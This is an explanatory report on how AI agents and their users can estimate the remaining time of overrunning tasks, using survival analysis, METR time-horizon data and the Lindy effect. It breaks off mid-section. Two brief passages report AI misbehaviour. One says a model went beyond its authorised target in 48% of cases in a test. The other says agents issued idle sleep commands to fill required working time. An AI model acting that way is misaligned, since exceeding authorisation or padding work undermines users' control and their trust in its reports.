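# How AI agents should update expected time remaining when long tasks overrun

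## What counts as an overrun, and what can an agent do about one?

An AI agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, working inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files and search the web. It works until it judges the job done or something stops it. People now give agents jobs that last for hours, and some run well past the time anyone expected. The user or the agent then has to work out what the delay means and what to do about it.

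Suppose an online shop sometimes charges its customers twice, and its developer asks an agent to find and fix the fault. She expects this to take about 30 minutes. After 60 minutes the agent is still working and has reported neither success nor failure. It could be a minute from finishing, an hour from finishing, or permanently stuck.

The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, pieces about the length of a short word. In a *step*, the model writes an action, such as a command to run the shop's tests, and gets the result back. The *harness* is the software that passes those actions to the computer, feeds the results back and enforces limits. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses. The *agent* is the model and the harness together. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a set of tests of how well agents handle time, uses the word in the same way.

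A *run*, which many papers call a trajectory, is one attempt at a task, including all the agent's actions and the results it saw. If the developer stops the agent and starts it afresh, the new attempt is a second run. A *budget* is a limit on a run's minutes, steps, tokens or money. A run that ends because it hits its budget is *censored*, since nobody learns how long it would have continued.

### Three clocks

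The developer's "30 minutes" may refer to the time a skilled person would need, the time until she gets her fix, or a rough amount of work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects the common reading of this as the length of time an agent can work on its own. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing the code in one go and looking up less. So if the developer based her 30-minute estimate on how long a colleague would take, she should have expected the agent to finish a good deal sooner, and at 60 minutes it has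 overrun by more than her estimate suggests.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete jobs that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to keep working on tasks for up to 60 hours of the agents' own running time.

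A task's human time is a rough measure of its difficulty, and it stays the same however long the agent runs. METR usually pays skilled contractors to attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed, but the contractors don't know the project beforehand, so someone who knows the code would probably be quicker. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that if the human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

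The time a person needs for a task can also be a poor guide to how hard an agent will find it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs steadily for longer tasks. The double-charging fault is at the top of the 2-to-30-minute range, so the developer learns little about the agent's chances from knowing that a colleague would need half an hour rather than five minutes.

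Wall-clock time is ordinary elapsed time. In AgentTime, a timer outside the agent's reach ran from when the agent received the task until its session ended, including time spent waiting for slow tests. How long a task takes by this measure depends heavily on the agent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives simulated times for OSWorld 2.0, a collection of computer-use tasks. They are roughly 40 minutes per task for Astra and roughly 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so an hour on one of these tasks would be slow for Astra but quick for Sol.

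The agent may have no measure of how late it is, because a language model has no internal clock. It has to infer the time from its input or get it from a tool. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 to spend 75 seconds on a hard exam question. The model reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes.

Steps and tokens measure how much the agent has done, but they aren't a reliable guide to wall-clock time or even to cost. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on a set of coding tasks in the Codex harness. But each Astra token costs two and a half times as much, so the two models cost about the same per task.

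In the shop example, if the agent has spent 40 of its 60 minutes waiting for a busy server to run the tests, it is late by the wall clock but on schedule in steps and tokens. If a fast provider is serving the model, the agent might use three times the planned tokens in the first 20 minutes, and the developer would notice only when she saw her bill. And if the fault turns out to be one that would take an expert three hours, an agent that needs 70 minutes is late against the developer's forecast but still much faster than the expert.

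None of these clocks measures progress. To judge progress, someone has to look at what the run has produced, such as whether the agent has reproduced the double charge, whether fewer tests fail than half an hour ago, or whether it keeps making the same edit and getting the same error. Time can also pass without any work being done. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 Astra runs, all with instructions to work for a set period, and found that 14 contained an explicit sleep command after the agent appeared to have finished.

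### Late compared with what?

An *overrun* is a run that has lasted longer than forecast, in minutes, steps or tokens. Either the run or the forecast can be at fault. When the agent at the shop overruns, it may be in trouble, or the developer may simply have guessed badly.

Even when a forecast is good, how much an overrun should worry her depends on what she meant by it. If 30 minutes was her median guess, half of all such runs will take longer, and she has hardly any reason to worry at minute 31. If she meant that nine in ten such fixes would be finished by then, only one run in ten should overrun, and she has some reason to check on the agent. Most people who say "about 30 minutes" have not decided which they mean.

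Agents' own forecasts are rough. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had three agents predict how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed each agent on the same tasks in separate runs with no time limit. The predictions missed by a typical factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. The shop's agent has run for twice as long as it forecast, which is a smaller miss than is typical for any of the three, so on that evidence alone the overrun is only a weak sign that something is wrong.

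The direction of the error matters too. Fable's forecasts were too high 63% of the time, Astra's 66% and Sol's 83%. Fable and Astra would therefore overrun their own forecasts on roughly one task in three, and Sol on about one in six. Because overruns are less common for Sol, they are a better reason to check the run, even though Sol is the worst forecaster of the three. A user needs the forecaster's record to judge how significant an overrun is.

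A forecast should also specify whose working time it estimates. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, the model Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer when asked about a skilled human professional than when asked about itself. If someone asks "how long will this take?" and gets the human figure, the agent will almost never exceed it, so the figure is of little use for detecting overruns.

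Once a run is late, the expected remaining time depends on the completion hazard, which is the chance of finishing in the next moment given that the run has not finished yet. It also depends on whether run lengths have a heavy tail, meaning that very long runs are common enough for the expected remaining time to grow as the run goes on.

### Five things to do at minute 60

The agent can **continue**, in which case the user waits longer and pays more. AgentTime runs cost on average about $4.50 with Sol, $13.50 with Fable and $18 with Astra at list prices, though these averages mix runs of about a minute with runs of many hours. Extra time often didn't improve the score. The longest period requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same at both for nearly two thirds of tasks and rose for only about a quarter. This is weaker evidence against continuing in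 the case of the shop's agent, which hasn't finished its task, because in many AgentTime runs the agent had finished and was filling the remaining time. On one OSWorld task, Fable stopped at a score of 36% when told to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when told to work for an hour.

Continuing has a less obvious risk when the task is very hard or impossible, because the agent may go beyond what it is authorised to do. In OpenAI's test of this behaviour, run without the safeguards it applies in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

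The agent can **re-plan**, which means staying in the same run and changing the approach. For example, it may have spent the hour in the payment code when the fault is a button that customers can press twice. Re-planning keeps everything the agent has learned about the shop but loses the work that went into the old approach. It also keeps whatever false belief led the agent to the payment code, because that belief is still in the text the model reads at every step.

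To **restart** is to abandon the run and begin a new one from scratch. The agent has to repeat the opening half hour, and it loses its true beliefs about the task along with its false ones. Whether a restart is worthwhile depends on how much luck affects the outcome. METR describes results for an older agent, built on GPT-5, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Restarting has a real chance of rescuing a failed run only on the tasks with mixed results. On the tasks where every run failed, a new run will most likely fail too.

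The agent can **ask for help** from the developer or from a stronger system. This report calls handing over a problem or decision in this way *escalation*. It takes up the human's attention, and the agent may sit idle until an answer comes. Needing help on long tasks is normal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI's agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention.

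But the human may be supervising several agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That is about 45 hours of running time, so if each agent asked one question an hour, the researcher would have to answer about 45 questions a day.

Finally, the agent can **give up**, which means stopping and saying that it has not done the job. The user doesn't get the result but spends nothing more on it. How bad this is depends a good deal on what the agent tells her. If it leaves a note that the double charge happens only on mobile phones and that the payment code is sound, the developer has gained something from the hour she spent. If it stops without a word, or reports a fix that does not work, she is worse off than if she had never asked.

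### Two opposite mistakes

An agent can err by continuing after evidence from the run shows that continuing cannot help (*over-persistence*), or by stopping or asking before it has made reasonable attempts (*premature handoff*).

Over-persistence is easy to confuse with lateness. Suppose an agent learns at minute 12 that the fault lies in the payment company's records, which it has no permission to read. If it spends the next 15 minutes repeatedly trying to read them, it has over-persisted but has not overrun. An agent that has narrowed the fault from forty files to two by minute 90 is at three times its forecast and has done nothing wrong. An agent hands off prematurely if it sees one test fail at minute 4 and asks the developer what to do.

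Both terms judge a choice by what the agent had seen when it made the choice. Two other terms depend on what would happen if the run continued. A *doomed run* is one that will not succeed however long it continues, and a *false abort* is a decision to stop a run that would have succeeded. An agent can reasonably continue a doomed run if nothing it has seen points to failure, and it can make a false abort even when the evidence favored stopping.

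A simple time limit trades one mistake against the other. If the developer tells her agent to hand over at minute 30, it will never waste her whole afternoon, but it will also hand back every slow job that was about to succeed. An eight-hour limit lets the slow jobs finish, but it also lets the hopeless ones run all day. To reduce both mistakes, she needs a way to tell slow jobs from hopeless ones while they are running, and elapsed time alone may not be enough.

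In this report, an agent escalates when it takes a problem to somebody else. Management researchers use the word in the opposite sense. They write of "escalation of commitment" when a manager keeps putting money into a failing project, often because of what the project has already cost. That is close to what this report calls over-persistence.

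## How does time already spent change the time still to expect?

People expect a train that is five minutes late to arrive at any moment, but they expect a kitchen renovation that is five months late to take months more. Both expectations can be right, because most late trains are only a little late, while late renovations are often very late. The developer at minute 60 needs to know which pattern her agent's runs follow. Depending on how run lengths vary around her 30-minute forecast, a sensible estimate of the remaining time could be two minutes or nearly two hours.

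The run lengths here are the agent's own, and the formulas work equally well in minutes, steps or tokens, as long as the agent uses the same unit throughout.

### Survival, hazard and remaining time

Suppose the developer could start her agent on a huge number of jobs that all looked like this one at the outset, with no time limit. The *survival function* S(t) is the share of those runs still going at minute t. It starts at 1 and falls as runs finish. The *density* f(t) is the rate at which runs are finishing at minute t, as a share of all the runs that started. The completion hazard is the second divided by the first:

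h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

If 100 runs started, 24 are still going at minute 60, and about one finishes every two minutes, then the hazard is 0.5/24, or roughly 2% per minute. Engineers call the same quantity the failure rate because they usually apply it to machines breaking, but here it is the rate at which the remaining runs finish.

Expected remaining time is the average further running time of the runs that have got as far as minute t:

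m(t) = [the integral of S(u) from u = t to infinity] / S(t)

Among the runs still going at minute t, the share that will still be going at a later minute u is S(u)/S(t). Adding up those shares over all later minutes gives the average number of minutes left, which statisticians call the mean residual life. *Mean Residual Life* (Guess and Proschan, 1985) traces its use back to the third century AD, and actuaries still use it to set life insurance rates.

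The hazard describes only the next moment, while m(t) takes in the whole future. One equation connects them:

m′(t) = m(t)h(t) − 1

The left-hand side is the rate at which the expected remaining time changes as time passes. The −1 accounts for the minute that has just passed. The m(t)h(t) term accounts for the runs that finished during that minute, since the runs still going are longer on average. When the hazard is high enough for m(t)h(t) to exceed 1, the expected remaining time increases. *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life* (Bradley and Gupta, 2003) shows that if the hazard falls towards zero, the expected remaining time grows without limit.

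### One forecast, six different waits

The table gives the *median* remaining time, so half of the runs still going will finish sooner than that. The median total is 30 minutes in every row, so the developer's forecast is equally good in all of them.

| Distribution of run lengths | Completion hazard | Left at minute 30 | Left at minute 60 | Left at minute 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, deviation 10 | rises | 7 min | 2 min | under 1 min |
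| Weibull, k = 2 | rises | 12 min | 7 min | 4 min |
| Exponential | constant | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | rises, then falls | 29 min | 36 min | 50 min |
| Pareto, a = 2 | falls | 12 min | 25 min | 50 min |
| Weibull, k = ½ | falls | 90 min | 115 min | 150 min |

The **normal** distribution is the bell curve, with S(t) = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ), where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and Φ the cumulative bell curve. With a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, about two thirds of runs take between 20 and 40 minutes. The hazard keeps rising, so the remaining time keeps falling: it is 7 minutes at minute 30 and 4 at minute 40. Cook (2012) points out in *The Lindy effect* that human lifetimes behave roughly like this: the older a person is, the fewer years he can expect to have left. But only about one run in 740 would reach minute 60. If the developer's agent is still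 running then, she should doubt that the bell curve fits before she relies on its estimate of two more minutes.

In the **exponential** case, S(t) = exp(−λt) and the hazard is the constant λ. However long the task has already run, the expected remaining time is 1/λ, here about 43 minutes, and the median remaining time is 30 minutes. Radioactive decay follows this pattern. An agent's completion time would too if the agent kept guessing at fixes, learned nothing from its failures, and had the same small chance of success with each guess.

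The **Weibull** distribution has S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^k) and hazard (k/b)(t/b)^(k−1), where b sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is above 1, the hazard rises over time and the expected remaining time falls. If k is below 1, the hazard falls and the expected remaining time rises. At k = 1 the distribution is exponential, and both stay constant. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), which studies how long stored facts stay current before newer ones replace them, keeps the Weibull because it allows both rising and falling hazards, even though a lognormal fitted its data better.

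A run length is **lognormal** if its logarithm follows a bell curve, so S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/M)/σ), where M is the median and σ (sigma) is the spread of the logarithm. Errors are then symmetrical as ratios, so a run is as likely to take more than twice the median as less than half of it. With σ = 1, each happens in about 24% of runs. If the median is also 30 minutes, the hazard climbs to nearly 3% per minute shortly before minute 20, then drops to about 2.1% at minute 60 and 1.5% at minute 120. Median remaining time falls from 30 minutes at the start to about 26 near minute 10, returns to 29 by minute 30, and keeps growing.

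Averages are longer than medians here because a few very long runs raise them. The lognormal's expected remaining time is 53 minutes at minute 30, 66 at minute 60 and 89 at minute 120. At minute 60, m(t)h(t) is about 66 × 0.0214, or 1.41, so each further minute of waiting adds about 0.4 minutes to the expected remaining time.

The **Pareto** distribution has S(t) = (t₀/t)^a for times beyond some minimum t₀, and a hazard of a/t. For an exponent a above 1, the integral works out to an expected remaining time of

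m(t) = t/(a − 1)

When a = 2, the expected time remaining equals the time already spent, so a run that has lasted an hour will last another hour on average. When a is 1 or less, very long runs are so common that the average is infinite, even though every run eventually finishes.

At minute 30, the Weibull with k = 2 and the Pareto both give an expected 12 minutes remaining. By minute 120, the Weibull gives 4 minutes and the Pareto gives 50. To choose between them, the developer needs data on long runs, because runs that ended near their forecasts would hardly help.

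The less accurate an agent's forecasts are, the more time it should expect to need once it has overrun. With sigma 1, half of all runs land within a factor of two of the median, which is more accurate than any of the three agents in AgentTime. The best of them typically missed by a factor of 2.6, which corresponds to a sigma of roughly 1.4. At that sigma, the median wait at minute 60 is about 64 minutes, compared with 36 at sigma 1.

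### Runs that never finish

In all six rows, every run eventually finishes. Real agents sometimes get permanently stuck, so the developer has to allow for that too.

Medical statisticians met the same problem decades ago. Some cancer patients relapse sooner or later, and others are cured and never will. *Mixture cure models*, which *A parametric mixture cure rate model with competing risks* (2026) traces to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952, treat the population as a blend of the two groups. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the blend as

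S(t) = (1 − p) + p·Sᵤ(t)

where p is the share of patients who will relapse eventually and Sᵤ(t) is the survival function for those patients alone. For agents, the event is finishing, so the "cured" runs are the doomed ones. Never relapsing is the best outcome for a patient, and never finishing is the worst for a run, but the algebra doesn't care.

Suppose that 20% of runs on jobs like the shop's are doomed and the rest follow the lognormal with median 30 and sigma 1. Of 1,000 runs:

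| Minute | Still running | Of these, doomed | Chance a live run is doomed | Chance of finishing in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 60% |
| 30 | 600 | 200 | 33% | 49% |
| 60 | 395 | 200 | 51% | 33% |
| 120 | 266 | 200 | 75% | 14% |

All 200 doomed runs appear in every row, while the others drop out as they finish. If d is the share of runs doomed at the start, a run still going at minute t is doomed with probability d / (d + (1 − d)Sᵤ(t)), where Sᵤ(t) is the share of the other runs still going at minute t.

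The expected remaining time of a live run is now infinite, because S(t) never drops below 0.2 and the area under it grows without limit. *A General Approach for Cure Models in Survival Analysis* (2017) defines a cured case as one whose time to the event is infinite. Any average that includes an infinite value is itself infinite, so the expected time is infinite even if only one run in a thousand is doomed. A time limit would make the average finite, but it would then measure how long the run will occupy the computer, not how long the developer will wait for her fix.

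The median time remaining stays finite a little longer. At minute 30 it is about 65 minutes, compared with 29 if every run eventually finished. By minute 60, more than half of the runs still going will never finish, so the median is infinite too.

An agent that answers "how much longer?" with a single number is therefore either giving an infinite one or assuming, without saying so, that it will finish. It should give the chance of finishing and, separately, a range for the time it will need if it does. At minute 60 in this example, the agent could report: "There's about an even chance that I finish this. If I do, it will probably take between 5 minutes and two and a half hours more, and half of such runs finish within another 36 minutes." The range covers the middle 80% of runs that will finish.

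How quickly the chance that a run is doomed rises during an overrun depends on the share of runs that are doomed and on how much successful runs vary in length. The developer may not know either well. If 5% of runs are doomed instead of 20%, the chance that a run still going is doomed is only 18% at minute 60 and 39% at minute 120. If 20% are doomed but the successful runs follow the bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, that chance is above 99% at minute 60, because hardly any successful run takes that long. So an overrun is much stronger evidence that a run is doomed on routine jobs with predictable lengths than on open-ended debugging.

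The table also doesn't account for stuck agents that crash or give up. The more readily an agent gives up when stuck, the less likely it is that a run still live after a long time is doomed. If half of the doomed runs had stopped this way by minute 60, the chance that a live run was doomed would be 34%, not 51%.

Time limits make it hard to estimate the doomed share from a log of old runs. If the developer had always stopped her agents after an hour, about 40% of the runs in this example's log would be unfinished, and their running times would not show which half were doomed and which half were slow. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a leukaemia trial. In the full record, which covers more than seven years, the share of patients who remain well eventually levels off. When they cut the same data at one year, that share is still falling at the end.

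One method in their tutorial accepts a cure model only if the estimated cured share is above 2.5% and the ratio of uncured survival to overall survival is below 5% at the end of the record. If the shop's agent followed the 20% example, the developer would have to let runs continue for about five hours, ten times her forecast, to meet the second condition.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also warn that a cure model describes proportions in a population and is not a tool for classifying individuals. The 51% at minute 60 describes all the runs that get that far when nothing else is known about them, so it isn't a diagnosis of this agent.

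### An overrun may only reveal the kind of task

The completion hazard can fall even if the agent gets no worse at the job the longer it works. Suppose half of the shop's faults are simple and half are tangled, and nobody can tell which is which at the start. Simple faults take 15 minutes on average and tangled ones take 120, each with a constant hazard, so the agent gets neither better nor worse at the job during a run.

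At the start, the average hazard is 3.75% per minute and the expected remaining time is 67.5 minutes. By minute 30, most of the simple faults are fixed, and 85% of the runs still going involve tangled ones. The average hazard has fallen to 1.7% per minute, and the expected remaining time has risen to about 104 minutes. By minute 60, 97% of the remaining runs involve tangled faults, the average hazard is 1.0% per minute, and the expected remaining time is about 117 minutes. No individual run has slowed down; the expected remaining time rises because a growing share of the unfinished runs involve tangled faults.

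The statistician Frank Proschan showed in 1963 that this holds for any mixture of constant hazards, and the proof is short. Let a share pᵢ of tasks have the constant hazard λᵢ. At minute t, the runs of kind i that are still going make up a share

wᵢ(t) = pᵢ exp(−λᵢt) / [the sum of pⱼ exp(−λⱼt) over all kinds j]

of the live runs. The overall hazard is the average of the individual hazards in those proportions, h(t) = Σ wᵢ(t)λᵢ. Differentiating it gives

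h′(t) = −[Σ wᵢλᵢ² − (Σ wᵢλᵢ)²]

The quantity in square brackets is the variance of the hazards among the live runs. A variance can't be negative, so the overall hazard can never rise, and it stays level only if all the live runs have the same hazard. The intuition, given in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials* (Mi, 1998), is that the low-hazard group makes up a growing proportion of the live runs as time passes.

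Mixing different kinds of task can also hide rising hazards. Suppose half of faults are simple and half are tangled, with normally distributed repair times. Simple faults take 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and tangled ones take 100 minutes, with a standard deviation of 20. For either kind, the expected remaining time falls with every minute. But for a run of unknown kind, it rises from about 49 minutes at minute 15 to about 65 at minute 35, because by then nearly all the simple faults have been fixed. After that it falls steadily. An overrun raises the expected total time mainly when it shows that the fault is tangled, and the next hour adds little more.

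So the length of a delay can be evidence about the task without causing anything, and how useful that evidence is depends on what the agent already knew. In the constant-hazard example, an agent that recognised a tangled fault in the first minute would have expected to need 120 more minutes, and it should still expect 120 more at minute 60, because the delay gives it no new information. An agent that couldn't tell which fault it had should have raised its estimate of the time remaining from 67.5 minutes to 117. If an agent reads the code at minute 20, concludes that the fault is tangled, and then lengthens its estimate again at minute 60 because it is late, it counts the same evidence twice.

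An agent may be unsure of a constant hazard without having distinct kinds of run in mind. For this case, Dorsch's *The Lindy Effect* describes the unknown hazard with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers with a shape α and a second parameter β. If the run is still going at time t, the update leaves α unchanged and replaces β with β + t. Expected remaining time is then (β + t)/(α − 1), provided α is above 1. With α = 3, every minute without a result adds half a minute to the expected wait. A large α means the agent was already nearly sure of the hazard, so at α = 101 an extra hour without a result adds only 36 seconds.

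Similar arithmetic applies to failure hazards. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord argues that AI agents' hazards probably decline, contrary to his earlier hypothesis.

### Predicting a total from the time so far

The *Lindy effect* is the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have more time left. It is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians reportedly worked out that a show that had run for two weeks could expect to run for two more, and one that had run for two years could expect another two. In its strict form, expected remaining time is proportional to age, m(t) = ct. Substituting this into m′ = mh − 1 gives a hazard of (1 + c)/(ct), which is the hazard of a Pareto distribution with exponent a = 1 + 1/c. In the comedians' rule, expected remaining time equals age, so c = 1 and a = 2. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*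 (2024) derives the same power law, through a longer argument, for the lifetimes of signals from alien technology.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect can arise even when each thing's hazard is constant or rising, although many people assume it needs a falling hazard. The tangled and simple faults are one example. The developer can therefore see a Lindy effect in her agent's runs without assuming that a run becomes less likely to finish soon the longer it continues.

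The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule meant to predict how long almost anything will last. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, applied the same reasoning to the human species and estimated a total lifespan of 0.2 million to 8 million years, at 95% confidence.

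In its general form, Gott's rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last at least Y times as long again as it already has. For an agent 60 minutes into a task, the rule gives an even chance of at least another hour, and a 95% chance that the remaining time is between a minute and a half and 39 hours. The rule uses no information about agents, shops or payment code, so it is easy to apply but ignores evidence that could improve the estimate.

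*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000), a physicist's reply to Gott, gives a counterexample that closely resembles the developer's case. Terrorists lock you in a room with a timer that will release poison gas 30 minutes after it starts. You wake up when the timer shows that 20 minutes have passed. Gott's rule gives you a two-thirds chance of having at least 10 minutes left, but you know you have exactly 10. The rule also gives someone celebrating their fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100.

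Caves' correction is simple. Before the run starts, the developer has some distribution p(T) over its total length T. This is her *prior*. When she finds that it is still going at minute t, she rules out every total shorter than t and scales up the rest:

p(T | still running at t) = p(T)/S(t) for T > t, and 0 otherwise

All the numbers in the tables come from this step. It gives Gott's predictions only if the prior is proportional to 1/T², which makes the survival function proportional to 1/T, a Pareto with a = 1. Caves argues that such a prior suits someone who can't identify any time scale for the thing in question. The developer can identify one, because she expected the task to take about half an hour.

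*Space Longevity* reports a test of Gott's rule on the 313 world leaders in power on one day in May 1993. The rule's 95% intervals were right for 94.55% of them, with one case still open. Caves' argument explains why a test like this should succeed. At a random moment, a random member of any population of things in progress is equally likely to be at any point in its life, so about 95% of them will be in the middle 95% of their lives. If a company has a thousand agents running steadily, roughly half are past the midpoint of their runs at any given moment, whatever the distribution of run lengths. But individual cases can need very different predictions, as with a leader one week into a fixed term and another one week from the end. Knowing the proportion for the whole group doesn't help a developer predict the time remaining for one agent whose starting time she knows.

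People seem to have some sense of the right prior. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to predict totals from partial amounts, such as how long a man of a given age will live or how much a film that has taken $10 million so far will earn. For lifespans, which follow a bell curve, the best prediction stays near the average until the man approaches that age, then stays a little above his current age. For film earnings, which follow a power law, it is a constant multiple (about 1.5) of the takings so far. For the terms of US representatives, which fit an Erlang distribution, it is the time served so far plus a constant. The students' median answers followed the right pattern closely in most cases. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply with the same main title, asked whether individuals could predict this well or whether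 the accuracy came only from combining many people's answers.

The students did worse at predicting how long pharaohs reigned. Their guesses had the right pattern but were too high, and a follow-up group put a typical reign at 30 years, well above the true figure. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that people may have started from modern monarchs and not adjusted far enough. A developer who reasons from how long her colleagues take could make the same mistake.

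Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that the observer comes across the event at a random moment, so they give each possible total T an extra weight of 1/T. This assumption does not carry over to agents, because the developer saw the run start. With the extra weight, the lognormal would give her a median of 22 more minutes at minute 60 instead of 36. Caves argues that the weight is a mistake even for a passer-by who learns the starting time, because a passer-by is more likely to come across long runs than short ones, which cancels the 1/T weight.

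The remaining objection to every calculation of this kind is that the answer depends on the prior. Caves shows how much by applying three different priors to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years, a constant hazard of one in 60 per year gives 13%, and a compromise that treats past survival as some evidence of future survival gives 31%.

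The objection is serious, but an overrun is also evidence about whether the prior is right. Suppose the developer starts 95% confident in the bell curve with a deviation of 10 and 5% confident in the lognormal. Only 0.13% of runs would last to minute 60 under the bell curve, compared with 24% under the lognormal. If her run reaches minute 60, she should therefore be about 90% confident in the lognormal. So someone who is unsure about the distribution should usually lengthen her estimate after a big overrun, even if she began by expecting something like a train timetable.

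An agent can estimate the remaining time from a log of past runs, which is a better starting point than a guess. At minute t, the estimate is the average additional time taken by past runs that lasted beyond t. If five earlier jobs took 10, 20, 40, 90 and 240 minutes, the estimate at the start is 80 minutes. At minute 60, only the last two jobs count, with 30 and 180 minutes left, so the estimate rises to 105 minutes.

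Guess and Proschan estimate expected remaining life for 72 guinea pigs infected with tuberculosis. It fell from 142 days at the start to 79 days at day 79, then rose to 208 days at day 249, as the frailest animals died and left the hardiest. The 208-day figure comes from only six animals, and estimates for very late runs will usually rest on similarly few cases. Censored runs, which were stopped at a limit before finishing, also need care, because counting them as finished makes the estimate of remaining time too short. The usual remedy, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, counts such a run as unfinished up to the limit and excludes it after that.

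The developer can also observe the run itself, which none of these formulas take into account. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) restates Caves's case against Gott and adds that people can often improve a prediction by studying the thing as it progresses. If the agent has reproduced the double charge by minute 60, she should compare this run with earlier runs that had got that far, not with every run that was still going after an hour.

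## Do AI agents fail at a steady rate as tasks get longer?

The best-known data on agents and long tasks come from METR's time-horizon tests, and several researchers have fitted survival curves to them. These fits estimate a *failure hazard*, the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task given that it hasn't failed so far. They measure that stretch by the minutes a person would need, not by how long the agent has been running, so they are easy to misapply to a run that is taking longer than expected.

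### How METR draws the curve

The first of these fits used METR's original collection of 170 tasks. The enlarged collection holds 228, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve that it fits to each agent's results. In a slightly rearranged form it is

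p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The curve is called log-logistic because it is an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 15 minutes for a horizon of one hour and β = 1.

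The formula doesn't include the agent's own running time, so a run that fails after five minutes counts the same as one that fails after five hours.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed something simpler. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, which gives the exponential curve

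S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent fails at a steady rate, its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

A constant hazard rate fit the data well but not perfectly. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in its data, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is about 0.25, while a constant hazard rate would give 0.32. Ord considered the difference to be within the noise.

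His explanation was that long tasks are chains of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. It shows why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do two, which time horizons alone don't explain. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right and the same chance for Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of getting both right. It also implies that agents rarely recover from an early mistake.

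Unlike the agents' success rate, people's fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

### The hazard appears to fall

In January 2026, Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard of failure falls over time if the shape parameter k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. For every model, k was below 1. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people who attempted the same tasks.

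Ord changed his mind within two weeks because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with two parameters always fits at least as well as a special case with one. He puts k at about 0.6 for the typical agent.

The table shows how much difference this makes to three performers that all succeed on half of one-hour tasks.

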